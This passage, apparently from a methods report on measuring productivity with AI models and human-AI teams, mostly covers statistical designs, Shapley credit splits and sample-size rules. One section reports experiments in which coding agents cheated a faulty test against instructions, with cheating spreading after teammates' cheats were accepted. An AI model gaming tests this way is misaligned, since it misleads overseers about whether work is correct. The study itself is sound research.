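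Unlike a worker with a single employer, a team can use several models in the same month. The closest precedent is bank lending, where each borrower can have loans from several banks and each bank lends to many borrowers. This lets economists estimate separate effects for every bank and every borrower in each period. If the company records output separately for each model, an analyst could likewise include a separate constant for each team in each month, which would account for busy periods and holidays. If the company records only the team's total output, the analyst faces Carow's problem of several contributors sharing one result.

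### Why teams switch

Exogenous mobility is probably harder to defend when teams change AI models than when people change jobs. Changing jobs is difficult, while a team can change models in an afternoon because last week went badly. If that week was unlucky, regression to the mean will make the new model look better than the old one, even if the two are identical. A team may also switch because it has won a project that suits the new model, and then the model's estimated effect includes the effect of the easier work.

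Teams may also correctly judge which model suits them. If teams that write marketing copy gain 5% by moving from P to Q, and teams that write code gain 5% by moving from Q to P, neither model is better overall. The additive equation requires moves in opposite directions to have opposite effects, so gains in both directions suggest that teams are choosing models that suit their work or choosing when to switch. Microsoft's comparison of two coding agents could not include this check because it excluded engineers who had used both.

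A chief executive may change firms once or twice in a career, whereas a fixed version of an AI model can work for a thousand teams in the same week. Limited mobility would therefore be a smaller problem for studies of AI than for studies of executives, provided that enough teams switch models and the company records their output before and after.

An analyst who uses too many constants can still mistake noise for a finding. Suppose 40 teams each try three models over a year, which gives 480 monthly results. Estimating a separate constant for each team with each model takes 120 constants, 80 more than estimating one per team. By the arithmetic behind Fitza's result, those 80 would explain about 17% of the variation in output even if that variation were pure chance. A company that found such a figure might wrongly conclude that matching teams to models matters a great deal.

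More data would reduce the noise but would not change why teams switch. To address that, the company can choose at random which teams switch and when, so that a team's model no longer depends on whether it had a bad week.

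## Randomly re-forming teams

Random assignment also works for people. If an experimenter picks each manager's next team at random, the moves are unrelated to luck, so researchers don't have to assume exogenous mobility.

In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) randomly re-formed teams in a laboratory at the University of Essex. Of their 555 participants, 186 acted as managers throughout and 369 as workers. Each manager led four different teams of three, for about 15 minutes each, which produced 728 team sessions.

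The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's score was the lowest of its scores on the three. The manager decided who worked on what. The manager's screen showed the team's score but not which kind of problem it came from, so a good manager had to keep asking the others how they were doing.

### Why one team per manager is not enough

Suppose we know how well each team should have done, given its members' skills. These are invented scores relative to that expectation:

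| Manager | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femi | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gita | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

After one round, Femi looks like the better manager. His +0.9 might reflect skill at managing, getting on well with those two workers, or a lucky quarter of an hour, and we can't tell from one score how much each contributed.

After four rounds, Gita is ahead. When teams are random, good and bad matches tend to cancel out, but the average still includes what a manager brings to every team.

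### Three equations

The first equation predicts each team's score from its members' skills. Before the teams met, every participant worked alone on short tests of the same three kinds of problem. The regression is

G_g = γ_M × manager's test score + γ_W × workers' test scores + ε_g

G_g is team *g*'s score in standard deviations, and the residual ε_g is the part that the members' skills do not explain. Without this adjustment for skill, someone who solves many problems personally would be mistaken for a good manager.

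The second equation averages the residuals of the *n* teams that manager *i* led:

â_i = (1/*n*) × Σ ε_g

These averages differ partly by luck, since each covers only four teams. The third equation, a multilevel model, estimates how much the managers truly differ:

ε_gi = α_i + e_gi, where α_i has variance σ_α² and e_gi has variance σ²

Here α_i is the manager's true effect, and e_gi is the effect of match and luck in one session. With four teams each, the managers' averages have a variance of σ_α² + σ²/4. The model estimates σ² from the variation among each manager's teams and can then remove the σ²/4. Economists correct for limited-mobility bias in much the same way.

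Weidmann and colleagues estimated σ_α at 0.22 (p = 0.03), which means a manager one standard deviation better than average raises a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. Workers who are one standard deviation better at solving the problems raise it by 0.27. If the analysis skips the first equation, the manager effect grows to 0.28, because it then includes the manager's own problem-solving.

The spread of managers' effects is easier to estimate than any one manager's effect. The published coefficients imply that test scores explain about 12% of the variation in team scores, which leaves a variance of 0.88. Managers account for 0.22² = 0.05 of this. Averaging over four teams reduces the other 0.83 to 0.21, so the shrinkage weight on a manager's average is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.21), or about 0.19. Gita's +0.3 would shrink to +0.06. A manager would need to lead about 17 teams for the weight to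 reach one half.

Even so, managers' results in three rounds predicted how their teams did in the fourth (p < 0.01), which is hard to explain by luck. The evidence is weaker in the smaller sample of 90 managers chosen by lottery, where the estimate was 0.18 in one version of the analysis (p = 0.19) and 0.25 in another (p = 0.05).

### Volunteers and store managers

In 20 of the 39 laboratory sessions, the other 96 managers got the role because they had expressed the strongest wish to be in charge. Their teams scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams with managers chosen by lottery, and about 0.10 lower after adjusting for skills and other characteristics.

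Weidmann and colleagues conclude that volunteers perform worse. But the 95% interval for the unadjusted estimate, −0.27 to +0.02, includes zero, and it is probably too narrow because it treats teams as independent, although the experimenters randomized whole sessions. A safer conclusion is that wanting the job did not predict doing it well.

Weidmann and colleagues studied a South American retailer with 500 grocery stores to find out whether managers matter as much outside the laboratory. Headquarters did not move managers between stores at random, so the analysis returns to worker-and-firm regressions and their assumption about moves. Two checks support that assumption. Sales were flat just before managers moved, and the gains from moves to better stores were about as large as the losses from moves to worse ones. By this method, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised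 a store's sales by 25%, or about $4.1 million a year.

That figure is probably too high. An arrival counted as an improvement if the new manager's estimated effect was above the average for the store's existing managers. Those estimates came from the same sales records as the figure itself, so if sales happened to rise after a manager arrived, the rise increased her estimated effect and was also counted as a benefit of her arrival.

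The managers' results on separate skill tests avoid this circularity. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of economic decision-making (allocating scarce resources) had estimated effects 0.19 standard deviations higher, worth about 4.9% of monthly sales. This supports the laboratory finding that the same test predicted success, but headquarters may have sent good decision-makers to stores that were about to grow.

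### Pairs with and without AI

Nobody re-formed the teams in the two largest experiments on teamwork with AI, but both used lotteries to form them. In the Procter & Gamble trial that *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports, each pair joined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. These are the average quality scores in its four conditions, in standard deviations above people working alone without AI:

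| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (154 people) | 0.37 (155 people) | 0.37 |
| Pair | 0.24 (115 pairs) | 0.39 (126 pairs) | 0.15 |

The gain for pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.24). *The Cybernetic Teammate* tentatively uses the last column to split the gain for individuals into two parts. About 40% (0.15/0.37) would be help that pairs can use too, and the other 60% would come from AI doing what a teammate otherwise does. However, the p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.39 for the pairs' gain of 0.15, so the first part could be anywhere from none to all of the gain for individuals.

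Other results suggest AI may replace part of what a teammate does. Among people working alone without AI, technical staff proposed more technical ideas than commercial staff did, and with AI this difference disappeared. But a human partner may still help produce the best ideas. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 8% of individuals with AI (p = 0.06).

Each professional took part in one condition, on one day, with at most one partner. This design shows the average effect of AI on individuals and on pairs, but it doesn't show why a particular pair did well with AI. One member may be unusually good at using AI, the two may work well together, or they may have been lucky. To separate these explanations, the company would have to pair each person with several randomly chosen colleagues in turn.

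In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI until afterwards.

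People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner. The published totals imply about 5.8 ads each, compared with 3.8. But human pairs produced more per team, because two people working together made about 7.6 ads in the time that a person and an AI made 5.8.

On a seven-point scale, raters scored the AI teams' text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower than the other teams'. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team had similar click rates. The AI teams' rate was an estimated 1% lower, with an interval from 6% lower to 4% higher.

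None of this measures what the AI added, because nobody in the experiment worked alone, as Ju and Aral point out. If a person alone would have made 4.8 ads, the AI partner raised output by one ad and the human partner lowered it by one. If a person alone would have made 6.8, both partners lowered output. The experiment would have produced the same data in either case. The Procter & Gamble design avoids this problem because it includes people working alone.

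The human pairs were also unusual. About 43% of participants with a human partner thought their partner might be an AI. Ju and Aral left out 83 human pairs in which one person had dropped out or run out of time. This probably overstates how well human teams perform, since unreliable partners are a drawback of human teamwork.

### When colleagues without AI improve too

A lottery among individuals can give a wrong estimate of AI's effect even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose people in a company each finish 10 tasks a week, and AI raises this to 12. In each team of ten, the lottery gives AI to five people. These five share useful scripts and explanations with the other five, who now finish 11 each.

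| Team | People with AI | People without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | | 10 |
| Half have AI | 12 | 11 |
| Everyone has AI | 12 | |

A comparison within the mixed teams gives a gain of 12 − 11 = 1 task, half the true effect of 2. The lottery balanced the two groups, but the output of the people without AI no longer shows how much they would complete if no one on the team had AI.

The error is even larger for a company deciding how many licences to buy. Five licences raise a team's output by 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15 tasks a week, or 3 per licence, but the trial's estimate is only 1 per licence. If users instead create extra work for their colleagues, as happened in the open-source projects where experienced developers had more code to review, the trial overstates the gain.

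The remedy is to assign AI randomly to whole teams instead of individuals. Comparing teams in which everyone has AI with teams in which nobody does gives the full effect of 2 tasks, provided that the teams have little to do with each other. If they share code or customers, the random assignment has to be by department. Adding some mixed teams allows a direct measure of the spillover, by comparing people without AI in mixed teams with people in teams that have none (11 − 10 = 1 task). This design has a wider margin of error than randomizing individuals.

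Re-forming teams can reintroduce the spillover. If Ana has AI in the first round and joins a team without it in the second, her new colleagues benefit from what she learned. The experimenter can prevent most of this by keeping each person's access to AI the same for the whole study and re-forming teams only among people with the same access. The three equations then give separate estimates of the spread of manager effects for work with AI and for work without it.

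### AI agents that copy their teammates

Spillovers also occur between AI agents, where an experimenter can control exactly what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

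Among agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they worked in teams and saw in the shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Part of the difference came from the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 44% cheated.

A fairer comparison changes only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

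| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

One teammate's behaviour therefore had a large effect on each of these models. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Models differ in how easily they follow their teammates, and testing each model alone would not reveal this difference.

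Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of copying, because who had a cheating neighbour was no longer random after the first round, and agents may cheat more on some problems than on others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

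This means that an agent's contribution can vary from team to team. Randomly replacing one agent in a shared workspace may change what all the others do. The choice of outcome can make productivity even harder to measure. If a company counts programs that pass their tests, for example, a team will appear more productive as cheating spreads.

One advantage of using agents rather than people as subjects is that the experimenter can erase their memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. An experimenter can therefore re-form teams of agents many times with little carry-over, as long as each agent starts afresh.

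### Changing one role and keeping the rest

To measure one team member's contribution, an experimenter can replace that member and keep everything else the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this design to compare AI models with human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. Good research results can come from choosing the right experiments or from programming them well, so TasteVal splits these jobs between two roles. The Researcher proposes experiments and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code without knowing whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

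Twenty-four experts and 20 models took the Researcher's role on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. Each expert worked on one of the tasks, and each model generally made six attempts at every task. An attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI models. The outcome is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

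Both times are for reaching the same score. If an expert's best result took 40 hours of computing and a model matched it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was demanding for the model because the expert's record on each task was the best of at least two people's attempts, while the model's figure averaged all its attempts.

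Since everyone used the same Coder, better programming by the Researcher can't explain the result. The 2.3 measures the effect of replacing an expert with a model rather than uplift, because the experts were not allowed AI help in designing their experiments. To measure what the model adds to an expert's work, the experiment would need a third group, made up of experts who could consult the model.

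Because the Coder is fixed, the result also depends on how well the Researcher and Coder work together. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Coder come from the same company, so one may describe experiments in a way the other can easily follow. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the multiplier applies only to this Coder, these tasks, this computing budget and these experts.

They checked whether dividing the work in two distorts the results. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher with a separate Coder and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself. The ratio is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the division could still help or hurt by a fair amount. The check also covers only a model working with a copy of itself, where a poor match is least likely.

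A fuller test would vary the Coder as well. If every Researcher worked with several coding agents from different companies, its average result would measure what it contributes regardless of which Coder it works with, just as a manager's average over four teams measures what the manager contributes regardless of the team. Repeated attempts with each Coder would help distinguish a good match from a lucky run.

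## Separating the user's skill from the model's

Replacing a human researcher with a model, as TasteVal did, does not show how to divide the credit when a person and an AI produce something together. If each makes the other more productive, there is no single correct way to divide it.

Suppose a person working alone scores 40 on a project, an AI working alone scores 30, and the two together score 100. If the person starts and the AI joins, the AI adds 60. If the AI starts, it contributes 30 and the person adds 70. The AI's contribution depends on the order because 30 of the 100 points exist only when both take part, and whoever joins second is credited with all of them.

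In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over the possible orders. With two parties, and a score of zero if nobody works,

AI's Shapley value = ½ × AI alone + ½ × (both − person alone) = ½ × 30 + ½ × 60 = 45

The person's value is ½ × 40 + ½ × 70 = 55, so the person and the model each get half of the 30 extra points. According to *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), this is the only additive rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total; a party that never changes the result gets nothing; parties that always contribute equally get equal shares; and if a score is the sum of two other scores, each party's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two scores.

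That makes it a reasonable way to share out credit, but most decisions need one of the other figures:

| Practical question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Should we buy the AI for someone who already does this work? | The AI adds 60 |
| What would the AI produce if no person were available? | 30 |
| Should we keep a person on work the AI could do alone? | The person adds 70 |
| How should the two sides split a payment for the joint result? | 45 for the AI, 55 for the person |

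A buyer who used the Shapley value would undervalue the AI by 15 points. The value also depends on how many parties the company counts. For example, the company might count the AI as two parties, a model and the software that connects it to the company's files, each useless without the other. The person's share would then fall from 55 to 50, even though the work is the same.

### Two abilities for each person

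The example assumes that all three scores are known, but in practice they come from different people working on questions of different difficulty. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, collected data that can be used to adjust for these differences. They paid people recruited online to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

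Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 11,008 of these answers, from 667 people on 396 questions. Their model has four ingredients:

1. Each question *j* has a difficulty β_j for people working alone.
2. Each person *i* has a solo ability θ_i.
3. The same person has a separate ability κ_i for working with AI, and each question's difficulty changes by γ_j when AI is available.
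4. An extended version adds the AI's own accuracy on each question, measured by giving the model the question 50 times with no person involved.

The first three give two equations:

alone: log odds of a correct answer = θ_i − β_j

with AI: log odds of a correct answer = κ_i − (β_j + γ_j)

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For example, if Ana's solo ability is 0.5 and a question's difficulty is 0.5, her log odds are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which means a 50% chance of being right. If her ability with AI is 2.0 and the AI raises the difficulty by 0.1, to 0.6, her log odds rise to 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, or about an 80% chance.

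The model can separate people's ability from the difficulty of the questions because about 20 people answered each question, roughly 5 alone and 15 with AI. Shared questions link people as workers who change jobs link firms. Three solo answers give little information about any one person's ability, so the model applies shrinkage, and Riedl and Weidmann make claims only about the whole group.

People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama alone scored 39%. After allowing for differences in people and questions, access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and access to Llama raised it by 16, though the intervals for the two estimates overlap. These gains are uplift, like the 60 in the example, although Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy. Someone who copied every answer from a better-informed AI would also show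 uplift.

### Did people just copy the AI?

Synergy requires the pair to do better than the AI alone as well, and here the 71% and 39% mislead. They come from a test in which the model had to reply with a single letter. The chatbots in the experiment could write out their reasoning, which helps a great deal with mathematics. Chang and colleagues also tested the models that way. Weighting their results by the number of questions in each subject gives:

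| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, replying with one letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free to write out its reasoning | 87% | 64% |
| People who went straight to the AI | 78% | 69% |

GPT-4o alone would have beaten the people it was helping by about 9 points. One reason is that participants could not paste the question into the chat and had to put it in their own words. In more than 300 conversations, a person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. The chatbot gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and in most of them the person's first message did not closely restate the question.

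People with Llama beat Llama alone by about 5 points. Nearly all of this gain came from moral reasoning, where Llama scored 49% and people without AI scored 79%. Someone who used Llama for mathematics and physics and answered the moral questions unaided would have scored about 70%, roughly the same as the actual pairs. Riedl and Weidmann count choosing well between the two answers as part of synergy, which is defensible, but this is a smaller achievement than working out an answer that neither the person nor Llama had.

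They ran several tests of whether copying explains the gains. In one, they separated the questions that each AI could solve alone from those it could not. People improved by 1.40 in log odds on the first kind and by 0.80 on the second, where copying should not help. However, they sorted the questions by the one-letter scores. Llama may well have solved some of the supposedly unsolvable ones in the chat, where it could reason step by step, and people could then have copied its answers.

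Another test used participants who answered each question alone before consulting the AI. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. Riedl and Weidmann added the share of correct first answers that people kept to the share of correct AI answers that they adopted. The sum would be 1 for someone who always copied the AI (0 + 1), never copied it (1 + 0) or tossed a coin (½ + ½). The actual sum was 1.47, which suggests that people could often tell which answer was right. But this test also relies on the AI's one-letter scores. If the chatbot was actually right on 50% of the questions marked as its failures and 95% of the others, someone who copied everything would reach 1.45.

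The extended model avoids this problem because it uses the scores from free replies. When both the person and the AI were more likely than not to be wrong, pairs scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always relying on whichever was stronger on that question (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). Choosing well between two answers could still explain that gain. If a person has a 40% chance of being right and the AI an independent 30%, at least one of them is right 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% of the time, which is the highest score that perfect choices could achieve. The model estimates that people one standard deviation above average at working with AI score 7.0 points above the ceiling calculated this way (interval 0.2 to 13.5). This is the best evidence that some pairs found answers neither member would have found alone, though the interval nearly reaches zero.

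The conversations show signs of both copying and synergy. In a pilot by Chang and colleagues, 66 wrong answers became right after a chat, and in 63 of those cases the new answer was the one the chatbot had given. But people sometimes succeeded on questions that the model alone got right less than a tenth of the time. In nearly half of these cases the chatbot had given the correct answer, so the person's messages had probably helped it. In the rest, the person picked the right option without being told it, by skill or by guessing.

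### Advice without a conversation

To check that their method does not always find synergy, Riedl and Weidmann applied it to an older experiment with 1,621 people and 65,840 answers. Participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, or solved logic problems from a law school admission test. Some saw an AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation, but could not ask it questions.

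| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with advice | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Logic problems | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

On average, people with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone. But on all 23 items that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without advice. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the extra accuracy available to someone who always knew when to trust the AI. The advantage on the logic problems may depend on which 20 problems were chosen. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 as a sample of all such problems, the interval for the advantage ran from −2.1 to 9.9 points.

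They conclude that conversation lets people benefit even when the AI would fail alone, while one-way advice does not. That is plausible, but the two datasets measure failure differently. Everyone in the advice experiment saw the same answer, so a recorded failure meant they had seen a wrong answer. In the chat data, an AI that failed the one-letter test may still have told the person the right answer. The tasks and the kinds of AI also differed. A fair test would use the same questions and randomly give people either a chatbot or its fixed answers.

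### Is working with AI a separate skill?

Riedl and Weidmann estimate a correlation of 0.34 (0.15 to 0.54) between ordinary problem-solving ability and the ability to work with AI. If working with AI needed only ordinary problem-solving skill, both abilities would rank people in the same order. A statistical model with two abilities per person also predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one. This is weaker evidence for two separate abilities than it seems, because the simpler model could also predict badly if there were a single ability that mattered less with AI.

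Among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, solo ability and ability with AI correlated at 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). Even if the correlation were 0.79, solo ability would leave 1 − 0.79² = 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained. But two separate measurements of solo ability correlated at only 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98), and the two intervals overlap. The abilities probably differ, though by less than a correlation of 0.34 would imply.

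In the extended model, a given advantage in solo ability raised the log odds of a correct answer only 0.46 times as much with AI as without it. The part of a person's ability with AI that solo ability does not predict also had a large effect, which was greater on questions the AI tended to get right.

Riedl and Weidmann also used a language model to rate how far each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and needed to be told. Higher ratings predicted better results with AI, but their link with solo results was not clearly different from zero. The ratings come from the same conversations that produced the results, so a clear prompt could raise both the rating and the result without special insight into the AI. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect.

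### Order, multiple choice and old models

Everyone worked alone first, so practice or tiredness could distort the gains. As a check, Riedl and Weidmann added 3,056 answers from participants who attempted a second set of questions alone before getting the AI. They did slightly worse on the second set, which suggests tiredness, so the gains may be slightly too low. This adjustment relies on a statistical model. Giving half the participants the AI first would have tested the effect of order directly, but what they learned from the AI might have carried over to their solo work.

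Multiple-choice questions cause two further problems. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but the equations have no term for guessing, so they count some luck as ability. Scores also have a ceiling, so someone who already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve. Riedl and Weidmann found that AI reduced the variance in ability by 59% and helped the weakest participants most, and they accept that the ceiling explains part of this. Strong users might gain more on a long report or a software project, which has no such ceiling.

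Each person used only one model, so the data cannot show whether some people work better with GPT-4o and others with Llama. Both models date from 2024, and today's best models would answer nearly all these questions correctly. Repeating the experiment with one of them would mainly test whether people pass on the question accurately and accept the answer. Measuring how well people catch the AI's mistakes would require harder tasks, on which it still fails fairly often.

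### Replaying prompts on another model

When a company upgrades its AI and results improve, the new model may be better or people may be using it better. Replay separates these effects by running the same prompts on both models. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment that used replay with image generators that are now obsolete. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts. Participants had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image, and software scored how similar each result was to the target.

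The researchers then ran the prompts written for each of the first two models on the other one as well. These are the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| Prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Written by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues divided the gain of 0.0164 as follows:

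model effect = old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model = 0.0084 (51%)

prompting effect = new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model = 0.0079 (48%)

As in the example with 40, 30 and 100, this division depends on the order. If the prompts change first, better prompting adds only 0.0020, or 12%, and the new model adds the other 88%. The prompting gain is not significantly different from zero. The Shapley average gives about 70% to the model and 30% to prompting. A company can use the original split to see what it will gain if staff keep reusing their saved prompts after an upgrade. The reverse order shows what staff would lose if they had to go back to the old model with their new prompts.

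The split is also imprecise. Judging from the published p-value, the prompting effect could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. Better prompting also could not simply be automated here. The version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote people's prompts lost 58% of the improvement, often because it added details that the target image did not contain.

Replay suited this experiment because the image generators had no memory, so each prompt stood alone. In a conversation, a person's second message responds to the model's first answer and may make no sense after a different answer.

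OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying past user conversations with a new model to forecast how it will behave. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. It does not separate the model's contribution to a gain from the user's.

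Such forecasts assume that people will keep asking for the same things in the same way. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that they began varying their wording again, much as new users do. People may also bring different tasks. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) gives an invented example in which two models both succeed on 90% of routine emails. On difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model writes such good routine emails that eight-ninths of its users' next requests are difficult, compared with one-ninth for the old model. Overall, the new model then succeeds on 72.2% of its requests and the old one on 83.3%.

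Li splits this −11.1-point difference into two parts. The new model is better by 1/9 × (70 − 30) = 4.4 points on the old model's mix of requests, but the change in the mix lowers its success rate by 7/9 × (90 − 70) = 15.6 points. Replay would measure only the 4.4-point gain, while a live trial that counted successful emails would measure the 11.1-point drop and favour the worse model. Li therefore recommends reporting the success rate for each kind of task separately, along with how often people attempted it.

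## How many people, tasks and teams are needed

Reporting results separately for each kind of task, as Li recommends, leaves less data for each estimate. A trial with too little data will probably miss a real effect, and if it finds one, it will probably overstate its size. Researchers can work out roughly how much data they need before a trial starts.

### The rule of 16

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and count a result as significant at the 5% level. Suppose *n* people work with AI and *n* others work without it. The outcome has a standard deviation of σ in each group, and the true effect is δ.

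1. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2σ²/*n*).
2. The result is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. Bad luck puts the estimate more than 0.84 standard errors below the true effect 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.
4. Setting δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ².

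Rounding up gives the rule that Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered for crude estimates:

*n* per group = 16σ²/δ²

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample (*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation*, 2024). If outcomes vary equally in both groups, an even split needs the smallest total sample, but a modest imbalance adds little to it. METR's first trial had 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, which made it only about 1% less efficient than an even split.

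For task times, both σ and δ are in logs, so a 10% cut in time is a change of 0.105 (ln 0.9 = −0.105). According to *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, an analyst who has only raw times can use the standard deviation divided by the mean as a rough substitute for σ.

### What 246 tasks could detect

The standard error of METR's first trial follows from the two ends of its 95% interval, a slowdown of 2% and one of 39%:

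(ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.079

The trial therefore had 80% power only for effects of at least 2.8 × 0.079 = 0.22, which means a cut in time of 20% or an increase of 25%. Detecting a 10% cut requires a standard error of 0.105/2.8 = 0.0376. If tasks were the only source of noise, the standard error would shrink with the square root of their number, so the trial would have needed

246 × (0.079/0.0376)² ≈ 1,100 tasks

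The rule of 16 gives the same answer. The trial's standard error implies that σ was about 0.62, so tasks commonly took half or nearly twice the expected time, even after adjustment for the developers' forecasts. The rule then gives 16 × 0.62²/0.105², or about 550 tasks in each group.

Adjusting for a measurement that correlates at *r* with the outcome removes a share *r*² of the variance. The forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with actual times. If the correlation was similar on the log scale, adjusting for them removed 36% of the variance, and a trial without them would have needed about 1,100/0.64 ≈ 1,700 tasks.

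### When more tasks stop helping

The figure of 1,100 tasks assumes that AI affects everyone equally. If it doesn't, the result also depends on which people happen to be in the trial, and giving them more tasks won't change that. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, express the spread of participants' average scores as

√(σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*)

Here σ_b measures lasting differences between people, σ_w measures how much one person varies from trial to trial, and *k* is the number of trials each person does. More trials shrink only the σ_w term. In a data set from a gambling task, increasing the trials per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200. With 200 people, going from 40 to 100 trials added little.

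In an AI trial where *J* people each do *k* tasks, half of them with AI, the same reasoning gives

standard error = √[(τ² + 4σ²/*k*) / *J*]

where τ is the standard deviation of the AI's true effect across people. Suppose τ is 0.2 and AI cuts time by 10% on average. Then about two-thirds of people fall between a 26% saving and a 10% loss. These are the numbers needed to detect that average cut:

| Tasks per person | People | Total tasks |
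|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 16 | 96 | 1,500 |
| 64 | 45 | 2,900 |
| 256 | 32 | 8,300 |
| Unlimited | 28 | Unlimited |

Sixteen developers would not be enough however many tasks they did. The minimum depends heavily on τ, which nobody has measured well. TFD's estimates for individual developers in METR's later trial averaged 7% and reached 25%, which suggests a τ of about 0.1. With that τ, the minimum would be about 7 people. The true spread is probably wider, because TFD's model shrinks individual estimates towards the average.

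These minimums apply to claims about people in general. A company that tests all its own staff and wants only the average effect on them can ignore differences between individuals, and 1,100 tasks are enough.

In reaction-time experiments, too, testing more people usually helps more than giving each person more tasks. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, drew thousands of small virtual experiments from large data sets, keeping the total number of trials fixed. For 14 of 19 effects, testing many people with few trials each gave more statistical power than testing few people with many trials each. In one comparison, experiments with 10 people and 20 trials per condition detected the effect 11.5% of the time, while those with 20 people and 10 trials per condition detected it 57.8% of the time.

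But Miller also found an effect that was close to zero in people's first two trials and reached full size only after 10 to 20. For that effect, spreading the trials across too many people reduced power. The benefit of AI may likewise grow with practice, so a study that gives each of 500 people two tasks could mostly measure how people perform with an unfamiliar tool.

### Lotteries over teams

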